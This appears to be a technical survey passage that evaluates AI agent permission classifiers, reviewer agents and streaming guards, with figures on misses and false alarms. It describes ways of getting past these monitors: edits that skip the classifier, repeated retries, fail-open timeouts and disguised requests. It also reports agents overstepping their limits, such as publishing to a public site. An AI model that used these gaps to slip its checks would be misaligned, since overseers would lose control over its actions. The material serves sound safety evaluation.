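| Sensitivity (d') | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.07 | 0.85 |

For both stages together, the calculation is

$$d' = z(0.83) - z(0.004) = 0.95 + 2.65 = 3.6$$

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can release actions but cannot block new ones. Adding it therefore could not increase false alarms or reduce misses. Its value depends on how selectively it releases actions. It released about 95% of the safe actions that the first stage had flagged and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

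The criterion therefore became much more permissive, but sensitivity also rose. If sensitivity had stayed the same, the same drop in false alarms would have raised misses to about 41%. This conclusion depends on the usual assumption that the evidence from safe and dangerous actions is equally spread out. If the evidence from dangerous actions were a little more than twice as spread out as the evidence from safe actions, a change of criterion alone could explain both pairs of rates.

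The sample of 52 cases is also very small. A 17% miss rate is nine actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%, which puts d' between 3.2 and 4.0. (The first stage's 6.6% is not a whole number of actions out of 52, so it is probably an average over repeated runs.) The cases came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

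### Danger recognised, consent misjudged

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might recognise that a force-push can overwrite the history of a shared project, but treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for one. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier took that approval as covering the new action.

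*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the wider problem as one of authorisation, not capability, because users rarely list what is off limits and the agent has to infer it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines the limit as the user's "effective mandate", the actions a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. Laboratory participants do not have to infer their limits, because the experimenter tells them in advance what the stop signal means.

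About three in five of the misses came from the reasoning stage, which released actions that the fast stage had flagged. More time doesn't prevent this kind of miss, though it can prevent one caused by a slow stop in the race model. In both misses in Bandara and colleagues' supermarket test, the agent similarly found the right rule, but its reasoning then led it to act against that rule.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether auto mode could tell what a user had authorised. They wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but often an unclear scope, such as one to cancel "my stale job" on a system where other people had jobs with similar names. The agent attempted 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised ones.

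Part of that figure reflects actions that the classifier doesn't check. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the proper command, it often edited the list instead, and such edits skip the classifier. But of the 160 changes the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Those rates give a d' of about zero, which means that on these tasks the classifier was no more likely to block an unauthorised change than an authorised one.

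Raising the stakes moved the criterion but did not improve sensitivity. When the requests concerned production systems or other shared resources, misses across all 253 changes fell from 88% to 75%, while false alarms rose from 9% to 35%.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Telling those targets apart often depended on facts about the system, such as who owned a job. Those facts would appear in tool results, which the classifier doesn't read. The false-alarm rate is somewhat inflated because the agent retried blocked commands and each retry was counted separately. The test used one acting model and the version of auto mode available in April 2026.

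Anthropic tried to fix the consent problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that helped more than it hurt. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a user who wants to clear a block currently has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers only one action.

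### What follows a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route rather than a way around the block. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. In March, the software ended the run if no user was present. The current version instead blocks the action and lets the agent carry on.

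That gives an unattended agent more chances. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten about 84% of the time. Real verdicts are probably not independent, because the attempts share the same user messages, and a classifier that has interpreted them correctly once may well do so again.

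Auto mode is fail-closed when a check times out or returns something unreadable.

A false alarm usually causes one retry, so the system can tolerate a fair number of them. Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous actions in ordinary coding, but if it were one in 1,000, then 100 out of 100,000 actions would be dangerous, and the two stages would block 83 of them. They would also block 0.4% of the 99,900 safe actions, which is about 400. Only 83 of the 483 blocks, or about one in six, would be correct.

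The first stage alone would block 93 of the dangerous actions but also about 8,500 safe ones, so only about one block in ninety would be correct. Adding the second stage lets through ten more dangerous actions but prevents about 8,100 needless interruptions for developers. The small number of overeager cases makes the miss rate uncertain, but this hardly affects the one-in-six estimate, since between 15% and 19% of blocks would be correct at any miss rate from 9% to 30%. The base rate matters far more. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, only about one block in fifty would be correct.

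By the same arithmetic, the number of blocks is a poor measure of how useful a veto component is. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, and takes this as evidence that it is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one block even if every action is safe.

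### People and the classifier on the same commands

Before making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command.

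The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also counted the commands that only one of them blocked, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers added little because they caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

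The study doesn't report a false-alarm rate for either side, but we can roughly estimate sensitivity and criterion using rates from ordinary use. If testers rejected 3% of safe prompts, the same share that users reject of all prompts, their d' was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier's d' would be about 3.9 and its criterion 0.7. By these estimates, the testers were much less sensitive and much more reluctant to block. But the false-alarm rates come from different people and different commands, and some of the prompts that users reject are dangerous.

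Paid testers also had little to lose, so developers working on their own projects might read more carefully. Anthropic's analysis of real sessions from May and June offers weak evidence on this. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

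### Why a fresh check need not tire

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline looks like the effect of time on task, but the study does not establish the cause. Fatigue may have contributed, as it does in long laboratory tasks. The testers may also have learned to expect harmless prompts, much as people searching for rare targets come to expect none. Without false-alarm rates for early and late prompts, a change in criterion is indistinguishable from a loss of sensitivity. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the vendor placed the commands at random, testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more common in the late group.

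The classifier's flat rate has a simpler explanation. A tester's boredom, habits and expectations carry over from one prompt to the next, but the classifier's parameters don't change during a session, and earlier checks can affect it only if they appear in its input. Given exactly the same text at the first check and the thousandth, it would be equally likely to block both times.

However, the text grows with every user message and tool call, which could dilute the relevant evidence. Removing tool results slows this growth but doesn't stop it. A long session also contains more approvals, which give the classifier more chances to make its typical mistake of treating consent to one action as consent to another.

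A user's instructions can also be lost when a summary replaces the older part of the conversation. If a user says "don't push" early on, the classifier treats this as a reason to block, but it has to find the sentence in the transcript at every check. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which the software stores outside the conversation.

Finally, the limit of twenty blocks can return control to the user late in a session, when the testers performed worst. A developer who has seen no prompts for hours may be less tired than a tester who has just seen fifty, but the study didn't test this.

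A tester's session of fifty-odd prompts is also short compared with an agent's overnight run. The flat rate is good evidence that giving many verdicts doesn't by itself weaken the classifier, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once the transcript is very long or the software has replaced part of it with a summary.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands, but can't use the network by default. It has to ask before doing anything outside these limits. Auto-review sends the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user. The reviewer originally ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

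Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer because training rewards the acting model for finishing the task, which pushes it to treat a boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* reads more than auto mode's classifier does. Its input normally includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts with read-only tools, though it rarely does. A reviewer with this information could find out who owns a job before the agent cancels it, but it is also more exposed to the agent's account of events and to whatever outsiders have written in the files.

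Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the flow with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have interrupted users for the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Auto-review denied seven in 10,000 actions, so it rarely blocks the agent. That rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions it catches, which the team tested mostly on synthetic cases.

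| Test | Share denied |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Planted instructions, three serious kinds of attack | 99.3% |
| Planted instructions, all kinds of attack | 90.2% |
| Hard monitoring test, at least one action denied in a harmful run | 96.1% |

According to the team, the reviewer judged most of the extra misses in the third row too minor to block, and researchers often agreed. The last row uses a more lenient measure than the others because it counts a denial anywhere in the run as a success, even after the harmful step.

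The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a separate sample that users had approved. If the other 0.9% are counted as false alarms, d' for overeager actions is about 3.7, close to auto mode's 3.6. These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because OpenAI's dangerous cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Human approval is also a doubtful standard for safety if people approve almost everything, and some of the 0.9% may have been correct blocks.

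After a denial, Codex has to find a substantially safer alternative or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the current turn. A user can override a denial for one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer still checks the retry and may refuse again. *Harness Engineering*, a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex blocks the action when the reviewer times out or gives an unreadable answer. Codex also tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe.

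The reviewer also has to judge whether the user has consented to an action. OpenAI (2026), describing its internal use of Codex, notes that Auto-review can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. Auto-review judges only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent can delete valuable work inside a folder it is allowed to edit without the reviewer seeing the command. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, so they don't offer Auto-review as a defence against deliberate deception.

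Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with Auto-review against instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The attacks succeeded less often against Claude Code. They almost always failed against the newest Claude models even with permission checks switched off, so most of the difference probably came from the acting models rather than the checks. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

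### Judging a command by its effects

The same command can be safe in one project and dangerous in another. For example, "make clean" runs whatever clean-up steps a project's files define, which may delete temporary files or the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 pairs of tasks around this problem. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one of them the program that the command ran would delete or overwrite an important file.

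A check that reads only the request and the command cannot tell a dangerous task from a safe one when both are the same, however capable the model. The team ran auto mode with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, as the classifier instead of Anthropic's own. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and the classifier blocked 3.9% of the safe ones.

Wu and colleagues' alternative, Caper, runs the command first, in a container that the software can restore to its earlier state. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. An approving model reads a short report of these effects, and the software then keeps or undoes the result. When Caper replaced the built-in check in Claude Code, with the same approving model, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% and false blocks from 3.9% to 2.0%. On a broader set of coding tasks, where the danger was often visible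 in the text, harm fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%.

In the team's own agent software, giving the approving model more of the conversation cut harm from 44.1% to 17.6% but raised false blocks, the share of safe tasks it blocked, from 52.0% to 61.8%. Asking the model to predict a command's effects cut harm to 3.9% but left false blocks at 61.8%. When the model was given the observed effects, harm was 7.8% and false blocks were only 1.0%. The extra conversation mostly made the model stricter, while the observed effects made it better at distinguishing safe tasks from unsafe ones.

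Anthropic has since given auto mode's classifier some evidence of this kind. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination. After Anthropic added more context about the environment, the classifier missed fewer of the synthetic attacks devised by Apollo Research, a safety company, including attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

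Wu and colleagues did not test Auto-review, because most of the harms in their tasks happen inside the default sandbox and would never reach the reviewer. Caper moves the point of no return from the start of a command to the moment when the software keeps the result, but only for effects that the software can undo. A message to another service cannot be recalled once it leaves the machine, so Caper runs each command with the network disconnected and reports any attempt to send one.

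## Vetoes with a deadline: streamed text and robot control

The approval checks in Claude Code and Codex hold an action until they reach a verdict, so a slow verdict costs time but doesn't let a dangerous command through. A parallel check has a deadline, and it loses if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{stop}} > t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here t_detect is the time from the start of the action to the verdict, t_stop is the time from the verdict to the end of the action, and t_harm is the time from the start of the action until the harm is irreversible.

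Suppose an agent starts deleting 10,000 files at 2,000 a second. If a parallel check takes 1.5 seconds to recognise the mistake and the software takes another half a second to end the command, 4,000 of the files will be gone. These times vary from one action to the next, as in the race model of human stopping, so a check's average speed is a poor guide to whether it will stop an action in time. A check that usually takes one second but occasionally takes ten will be too late mainly when it takes ten.

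A check that can wait has no deadline, but it may still lack the evidence it needs. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets a user's project running by changing the computer's main installation of the programming language Python. The change looks harmless at the time but breaks other software that relies on the old version. The paper's blocking check therefore uses a language model to predict both the immediate and later consequences of each proposed action.

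### Reading an answer as it appears

Chat assistants usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, and a later veto can't undo what the user has already read. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard for this situation. At every new token, the guard uses the user's request and the answer so far to label the answer safe, controversial or unsafe. The software flags the answer only after two bad labels in a row, which prevents one odd word from stopping a harmless answer but adds a token of delay.

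To teach the guard where an answer turns unsafe, the team cut training answers short at each token and had several models continue them. The team labeled a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a judge model, given only the text up to that token, also classified it as unsafe or controversial.

The team then had people mark the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 answers. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of the answers. Detection was harder when the text also included the model's reasoning, which is less orderly than a final answer. The guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 such samples.

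A guard that sees only part of the answer is also somewhat less accurate. On seven English test sets, the largest streaming guard had an average F1 score of 81.1 out of 100, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads the finished answer. F1 combines the share of unsafe answers a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

F1 gives full credit even if a flag comes on the last word of an answer, after the user has read the rest. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured timing on the same 813 answers. A flag counted as on time if it came before the end of the first unsafe sentence. The table compares Qwen3Guard-Stream with two versions of StreamGuard, the paper's own guard. The last column gives false alarms on harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones.

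| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict setting) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, trained on average risk | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, trained on worst-case risk | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

All three guards missed more unsafe answers than they caught late, and extra time would not have helped them catch the ones they missed. However, the definition of "on time" is generous, because the user may have read most of the unsafe sentence before the guard flags it.

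StreamGuard gains time by predicting how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. If an answer begins "To build a bomb, first you must", a guard that checks only the existing text may still label it safe. Kavumba and colleagues generated 16 continuations of each partial answer, scored how harmful each one was, and trained StreamGuard to predict the average score. Training on the most harmful continuation instead produced earlier flags but more false alarms.

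The guards' computing time hardly matters. They took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than an 8-billion-parameter model took to write its next token. Most of the detection delay comes from waiting for the text to contain enough evidence.

Engineers can save computing power by checking less often, which adds to that delay. *PGuard* (2026) describes a newer guard that scores each token using the same internal computation that produces the next one. The guard can run its classifier only once every p tokens, but then an unsafe token may go unexamined while up to p − 1 more appear.

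### Releasing text in checked pieces

An engineer can avoid most of this race by holding back each small piece of text until it passes a check. *SentGuard* (2026) holds back one sentence at a time. On one test set, it detected 90% of unsafe outputs within two sentences and nearly all within six. Across five test sets, it wrongly flagged about 7% of safe answers.

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) studies the same idea with fixed rules. If a rule forbids any text that contains both "color" and "shape", the software can release a piece containing "color" but must then withhold any piece containing "shape". It tracks which parts of each rule the text already contains, so it doesn't need to recheck the whole answer each time. In all 101,653 test cases, its decisions matched those of a slower program that rechecked everything. This shows that the software applies its rules at the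 right moment, but not that the rules cover every harmful text.

Sentence-by-sentence checking requires a fast guard. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that a guard that writes out its reasoning took about 10 seconds per verdict. If an assistant produced a sentence every second, about ten more sentences would be ready before the first verdict arrived. Na's own guard, which gives a verdict without writing anything, took 68 milliseconds.

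Na's guard interrupted 95% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way through, and withheld 88% of the harmful text. But it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. Repeated checking contributes to these false alarms, as it does when a guard reads a long input in pieces. If the verdicts were independent, a false-alarm rate of 3.3% per check would be enough to interrupt about 28.5% of harmless ten-sentence answers.

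When a veto stops an action partway through, evaluations should also measure how much harm was already done. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) counts the harmful frames a viewer has seen by the time the video stops. The same approach would suit an agent deleting files, with deleted files counted instead of frames.

### A veto at every step of a robot's movement

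A robot cannot always wait for a veto decision, because the objects around it may keep moving. In *CereVLA*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a veto component for a robot arm. It has to produce its decision within each control step, which lasts about 33 milliseconds at the intended rate of 30 steps a second.

A large model first plans a series of actions from camera images and a written instruction. At each step, a smaller model uses the latest readings to propose a correction to the planned action. The veto component can only cancel the correction and restore the planned action. It does so if the correction makes a real difference to the action and

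$$q_1 < \tau_1 \quad\text{and}\quad q_5 < \tau_5 \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \Delta \rVert \ge \delta$$

The first score, q₁, is the progress the software predicts after one step with the correction, minus the progress it predicts without it. Progress might mean moving the gripper closer to an object. The second, q₅, comes from a classifier that the team trained on five-step simulations with and without corrections, and a low score indicates harm. Δ is the difference between the two predicted outcomes, so the last condition prevents a veto when that difference is trivial. The thresholds τ₁, τ₅ and δ set how much evidence a veto requires. The software applies the rule again at the next step, so each veto lasts only one step.

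On a desktop graphics card, proposing a correction took 8.2 milliseconds and evaluating it took another 2.7. The total fits within a 33-millisecond step, but it excludes the large model's running time.

The team tested the arm by having it put an orange in a basket, with 40 trials for each version. It succeeded in 57.5% of trials with the plan alone, 82.5% with corrections, and 90% with corrections and the veto. Adding the veto produced only three more successes, which could easily be chance, especially as the team ran the three versions in separate batches.

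Simulations give clearer evidence. On one set of tasks, corrections without a veto rescued 13.25% of attempts but ruined another 13% that would have succeeded. With the veto, they rescued 15.5% and ruined 6.75%. The benefit was much smaller with a stronger planning model, which already succeeded about 94% of the time.

In a separate test, the component blocked 53.3% of harmful corrections and none of the useful ones. The one-step prediction alone blocked 80% of the harmful corrections but also a quarter of the useful ones. Requiring both scores to be low therefore made the component block less often. These percentages could come from as few as 15 harmful and 12 useful corrections, so the true rates could be quite different.

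Zeng and colleagues don't assume the planned action is safe. In the orange test, the plan alone failed in 17 of 40 trials. If the plan and the correction are both dangerous, the component can only choose between them.

### Switching to a verified backup

Runtime assurance, a design used for aircraft and other safety-critical machines, has a stronger fallback. In its classic form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a monitor watches it. Engineers have verified that a much simpler backup controller can keep the machine safe if it takes over within a known range of situations. The monitor has to switch to the backup before the machine leaves that range.

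The backup also needs time to work, so the veto has to come earlier. A car travelling at 20 metres a second needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If detecting the danger and switching controllers take half a second, the car covers 10 metres before it starts braking. The monitor therefore has to start reacting while the obstacle is at least 50 metres away. On a wet road that halved the braking force, the distance would be 90 metres, so the guarantee holds only for the conditions the engineers allowed for.

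CereVLA's rule compares two actions and picks the one that looks better, whereas a runtime-assurance monitor checks whether the backup can still prevent an accident. Verification is harder for an arm that handles loose household objects, because engineers would have to specify which of the many possible arrangements are safe. A software agent's fallback is often just to do nothing, but that can cause harm if it leaves a database half converted to a new format.

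### When no verdict arrives

If a blocking check misses its deadline, its fail-open or fail-closed setting determines whether the action goes ahead. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers, has such a setting. Before Kubernetes creates or changes something, it can send the request to an admission webhook, a separate web service that can reject it. Kubernetes waits ten seconds by default and thirty at most. If no answer arrives in that time, the default setting, "Fail", refuses the request, while "Ignore" lets it proceed.

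Under "Ignore", an overloaded webhook can let many requests through unchecked. Suppose it can check 100 requests a second but receives 120. Each second, the queue grows by 20 requests and the wait grows by 0.2 seconds. After 50 seconds, new requests wait longer than the ten-second limit, so Kubernetes lets them through unchecked. A 30-second limit would only postpone this to 150 seconds. The webhook might still judge every request correctly, so a test of its accuracy would not reveal the problem. A group of agents issuing many calls at once could overload their own check this way.

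"Fail" prevents these misses, but an overload then causes an outage because Kubernetes also rejects legitimate requests. It can even reject the request that would restart a crashed webhook.

A cap on the length of a guard's output can have the same effect as a time limit. A guard that writes out its reasoning first could reach the cap before it gives a verdict. If the software then treated the missing verdict as "safe", the system would fail open.

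### Less time to reason

Building a guard that answers quickly is different from cutting one off before it answers. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small language model twice on the same examples, once to write out its reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. The two versions had almost identical F1 scores, 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

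Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, built a guard that reasons through six steps of internal computation instead of written text. It matched the average F1 of a guard that writes out its reasoning and was 12.9 times as fast. It also scored about 8 points higher than LlamaGuard3, which gives a verdict without reasoning. But LlamaGuard3 was trained differently, so the internal steps may not explain the gain.

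Reasoning can also change which errors a guard makes. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that reasoning generally improved overall accuracy but made strict limits on false alarms harder to meet. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one guard caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning (d' of roughly 1.2) and 40% without it (d' of roughly 2.1).

The explanation seems to be overconfidence. After reasoning, the guard usually put the probability that a text was unsafe close to 0% or 100%, even when it was wrong. Raising the threshold therefore removed many correct blocks along with the false alarms. To see how this developed, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token and asked for a verdict. For one harmless text, the probability rose from 9% to 99%. The average also rose across other false alarms, but some rise was inevitable because the team had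 selected cases that ended with a high probability.

A guard with less time to reason may therefore lose little accuracy, and may even work better under a strict false-alarm limit, whereas a hurried person tends to respond before identifying the stimulus. But these experiments mostly tested guards on whether a text was harmful, which is often clear from its wording. Reasoning may help more when judging whether a user has authorised an action, as it did in auto mode, where the slower second stage released most of the safe actions that the fast stage had flagged.

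## How to test a veto component

The most direct way to find out what a veto component does is to remove it and see what changes. Jia (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*. In each agent, a single model made every choice, with no separate veto component. Jia varied whether the model could use a veto, a memory, a record of reasons and a description of its standing commitments. The study is a good template for a removal test, and it also shows how such a test can mislead.

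### Removing the veto information

On each trial, the model read about an event and answered with one of six codes: option A, option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or invalid. Option A was the correct answer by default. Jia then changed one detail. In the veto condition, a hard stop or constraint ruled out option A, so the correct answer was "veto". In other conditions, the decisive reason favored B instead of A, an earlier commitment conflicted with A, or an irrelevant cue appeared that should not have changed the answer.

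Jia compared four versions of the agent. One was complete, one lacked the veto and one lacked the record of reasons. The last had none of the four kinds of information and produced highly random output. The events came from seven collections of prompts, and the analysis used 57,816 scored answers. The veto score was

$$P(\text{veto} \mid \text{veto cue}) - P(\text{needless change} \mid \text{irrelevant cue})$$

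The subtraction prevents an agent from scoring well by vetoing everything, since that would give 1 − 1 = 0. Jia calculated a similar score for how well the agent followed a change of reason.

| Version of the agent | Veto score | Reason score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| Without the veto | −0.008 | 0.977 |
| Without the reasons | 0.954 | −0.044 |
| Without either, highly random | −0.001 | 0.002 |

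Removing the veto component eliminated vetoing but left the response to reasons intact, while removing the reasons eliminated that response and left vetoing intact. Neurologists look for the same pattern when they ask whether an injury can impair the ability to stop an action but not the ability to start one.

The pattern is weaker evidence here, because deleting a field from a prompt shows only that the model used that field's information. A person wearing earplugs would fail to stop at a tone, but this would not show that the brain has a separate process for stopping. The prompt also stated the rule for the component Jia removed, so the model may have been partly following an instruction to do without a veto. Jia makes no claim about hidden mechanisms inside the model.

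### Mismatched information and incomplete removal

In separate runs with four open models, Jia gave the agent the decisive information from a different event. Agents with the right information were more accurate in all 240 combinations of model, agent design and task, by an average of 90 percentage points. Another control did not see the event and chose actions at random, picking each action as often as the informed agent did. It was on average 59 points less accurate than the informed agent, so vetoing at the right rate does not explain that agent's success.

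A removal test can also fail because the removal is incomplete. When Jia deleted the relevant field but left other clues in the prompt, accuracy fell by only 4 points on average. A stricter deletion, tested on one of the models, reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. A tester who used only the weaker deletion might have concluded that the field hardly mattered.

Mismatched information can reveal a different fault. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4-mini was given a field that belonged to another event and followed it in 96% of trials, while Qwen3-max did so in 53%. Both figures fell to about 3% when a few lines of software checked whether the field belonged to the current event. A tester could similarly pair each proposed action with the transcript of a different task. If the veto component's verdicts stay the same, it is judging the action alone.

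### A battery of tests

A separate veto component is easier to test than the veto in Jia's agents, because an engineer can switch it off without changing the acting model's instructions. The table lists eight tests, and the last column describes, for each test, a result that would resemble a human failure.

| Test | What the tester changes | What to measure | Human-like failure |
|---|---|---|---|
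| On, off or random | The veto is active, switched off, or blocks random actions at the same rate | Harm done and tasks completed | Random blocks prevent as much harm as real ones |
| Matched pairs | One fact that makes the same action safe or dangerous | Hits, false alarms, d' and criterion | After many safe actions, the veto approves both members of a pair |
| Stop delay, for parallel checks | How long after the action starts the danger becomes visible | Share of actions stopped in time at each delay | Misses increase with the delay, and some remain even at zero |
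| Base rate | Dangerous actions make up 50%, 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the total | d' and criterion | The criterion rises as danger becomes rarer, while d' hardly changes |
| Load | Input length, the share of it that matters, and the number of rules | d' and criterion for each combination | Misses increase with the number of rules, but not for a rule that stays the same |
| Time on task | The same case comes early or late, with the context kept or cleared | Hits and false alarms | Misses increase with the number of verdicts, even when the text is no longer |
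| Deadline | Time allowed for a verdict | Misses, false alarms and missing verdicts | Verdicts arrive on time but approve more dangerous actions |
| Source of the action | The component's own agent or another model proposes it | Miss rate for each source | The component is more lenient towards its own agent |

None of these results alone would show that the cause is the same as in people. To find the cause, the tester has to intervene, for instance by clearing the context and checking whether the misses disappear.

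A test can compare the agent's behavior with the veto component on, with it off, and with random blocking at the same rate. The random condition is needed because any block interrupts the agent, which may then reconsider its plan or run out of time. Similarly, a striking event briefly suppresses all movement in people, whether or not it means "stop". Suppose the component blocks 50 of 1,000 actions, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. Random blocking at the same rate would stop an average of 0.5 dangerous actions. If harm is still equal under the component and random blocking, any reduction in harm comes from the interruptions rather than from the component's choice of which actions to block.

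The tester should run all three conditions in a sandbox and follow each run to its end, because a correct block may not solve the problem. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of them, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. This sample makes warnings look less useful than they are, because it excludes runs that succeeded because of a warning.

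*DMAIC-Bench* used matched versions of the same decision, a method that suits a veto component well. A pair counts as correct only if the component blocks the dangerous version and allows the safe one, so blocking everything and allowing everything both score zero. The pair score does not replace d', because two components with a d' of about 2 can have different pair scores. If verdicts on the two versions were independent, a component with 84% hits and 16% false alarms would get 71% of pairs right, while one with 98% hits and 50% false alarms would get 49%.

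A tester can check whether a parallel check works in time by varying the stop delay, which is the time between the start of an action and the first evidence that it is dangerous. This requires a harmless stand-in for a dangerous action, such as deleting copies of files over four seconds. The evidence can appear at the start, or one, two or three seconds later. If the check takes a second to recognise the danger and the software takes half a second to stop the command, the stop should succeed at every delay up to 2.5 seconds. Any misses at zero delay correspond to trigger failures in people, where the stopping process never starts, although here the tester can check a log to see directly whether the check started.

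**Base rate.** A component that judges each action separately should have the same hit rate at every base rate of dangerous actions. If it doesn't, the tester has probably changed the cases by accident. The test is worth running on a component that reads its own earlier verdicts. The easiest way is to give the component a recorded history of 999 safe actions and approvals, followed by one dangerous action, and compare its verdict on that action with its verdict after an equally long history in which half the actions were dangerous. Some histories should also include whether each verdict was right, because such feedback mattered in some of the human experiments on rare targets.

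**Load.** To separate the effects of length and dilution, the tester should vary them independently, using inputs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 words in which the relevant evidence takes up 1% or 10%. The extra evidence should add detail about the same action instead of copying one sentence, which avoids the repetition in *LongGuard*'s control. Adding prohibitions to the component's instructions comes closer to human load, as in the Dublin experiments with forbidden letters. The tester could increase the list from one prohibition to five and then fifty, keeping one rule the same throughout as a control.

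**Time on task.** Anthropic's classifier blocked about the same share of dangerous commands early and late in a session, but the number of verdicts and the length of the transcript grew together. Four conditions can separate them:

- early in the session, with the short transcript
- early, after adding unrelated text to make the transcript as long as a late one
- late, with the full transcript
- late, with everything cleared except the user's instructions and the proposed action

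If misses increase in both conditions with long transcripts, the cause is the amount of text. If they increase late in the session even after the transcript is cleared, the cause lies outside the text, perhaps in an overloaded server. Clearing must leave the user's prohibitions in place, because they are the evidence for blocking an action.

**Deadline.** Wang and colleagues propose a measure of coverage that suits this test:

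$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{required checks that ran before their deadline}}{\text{all required checks}}$$

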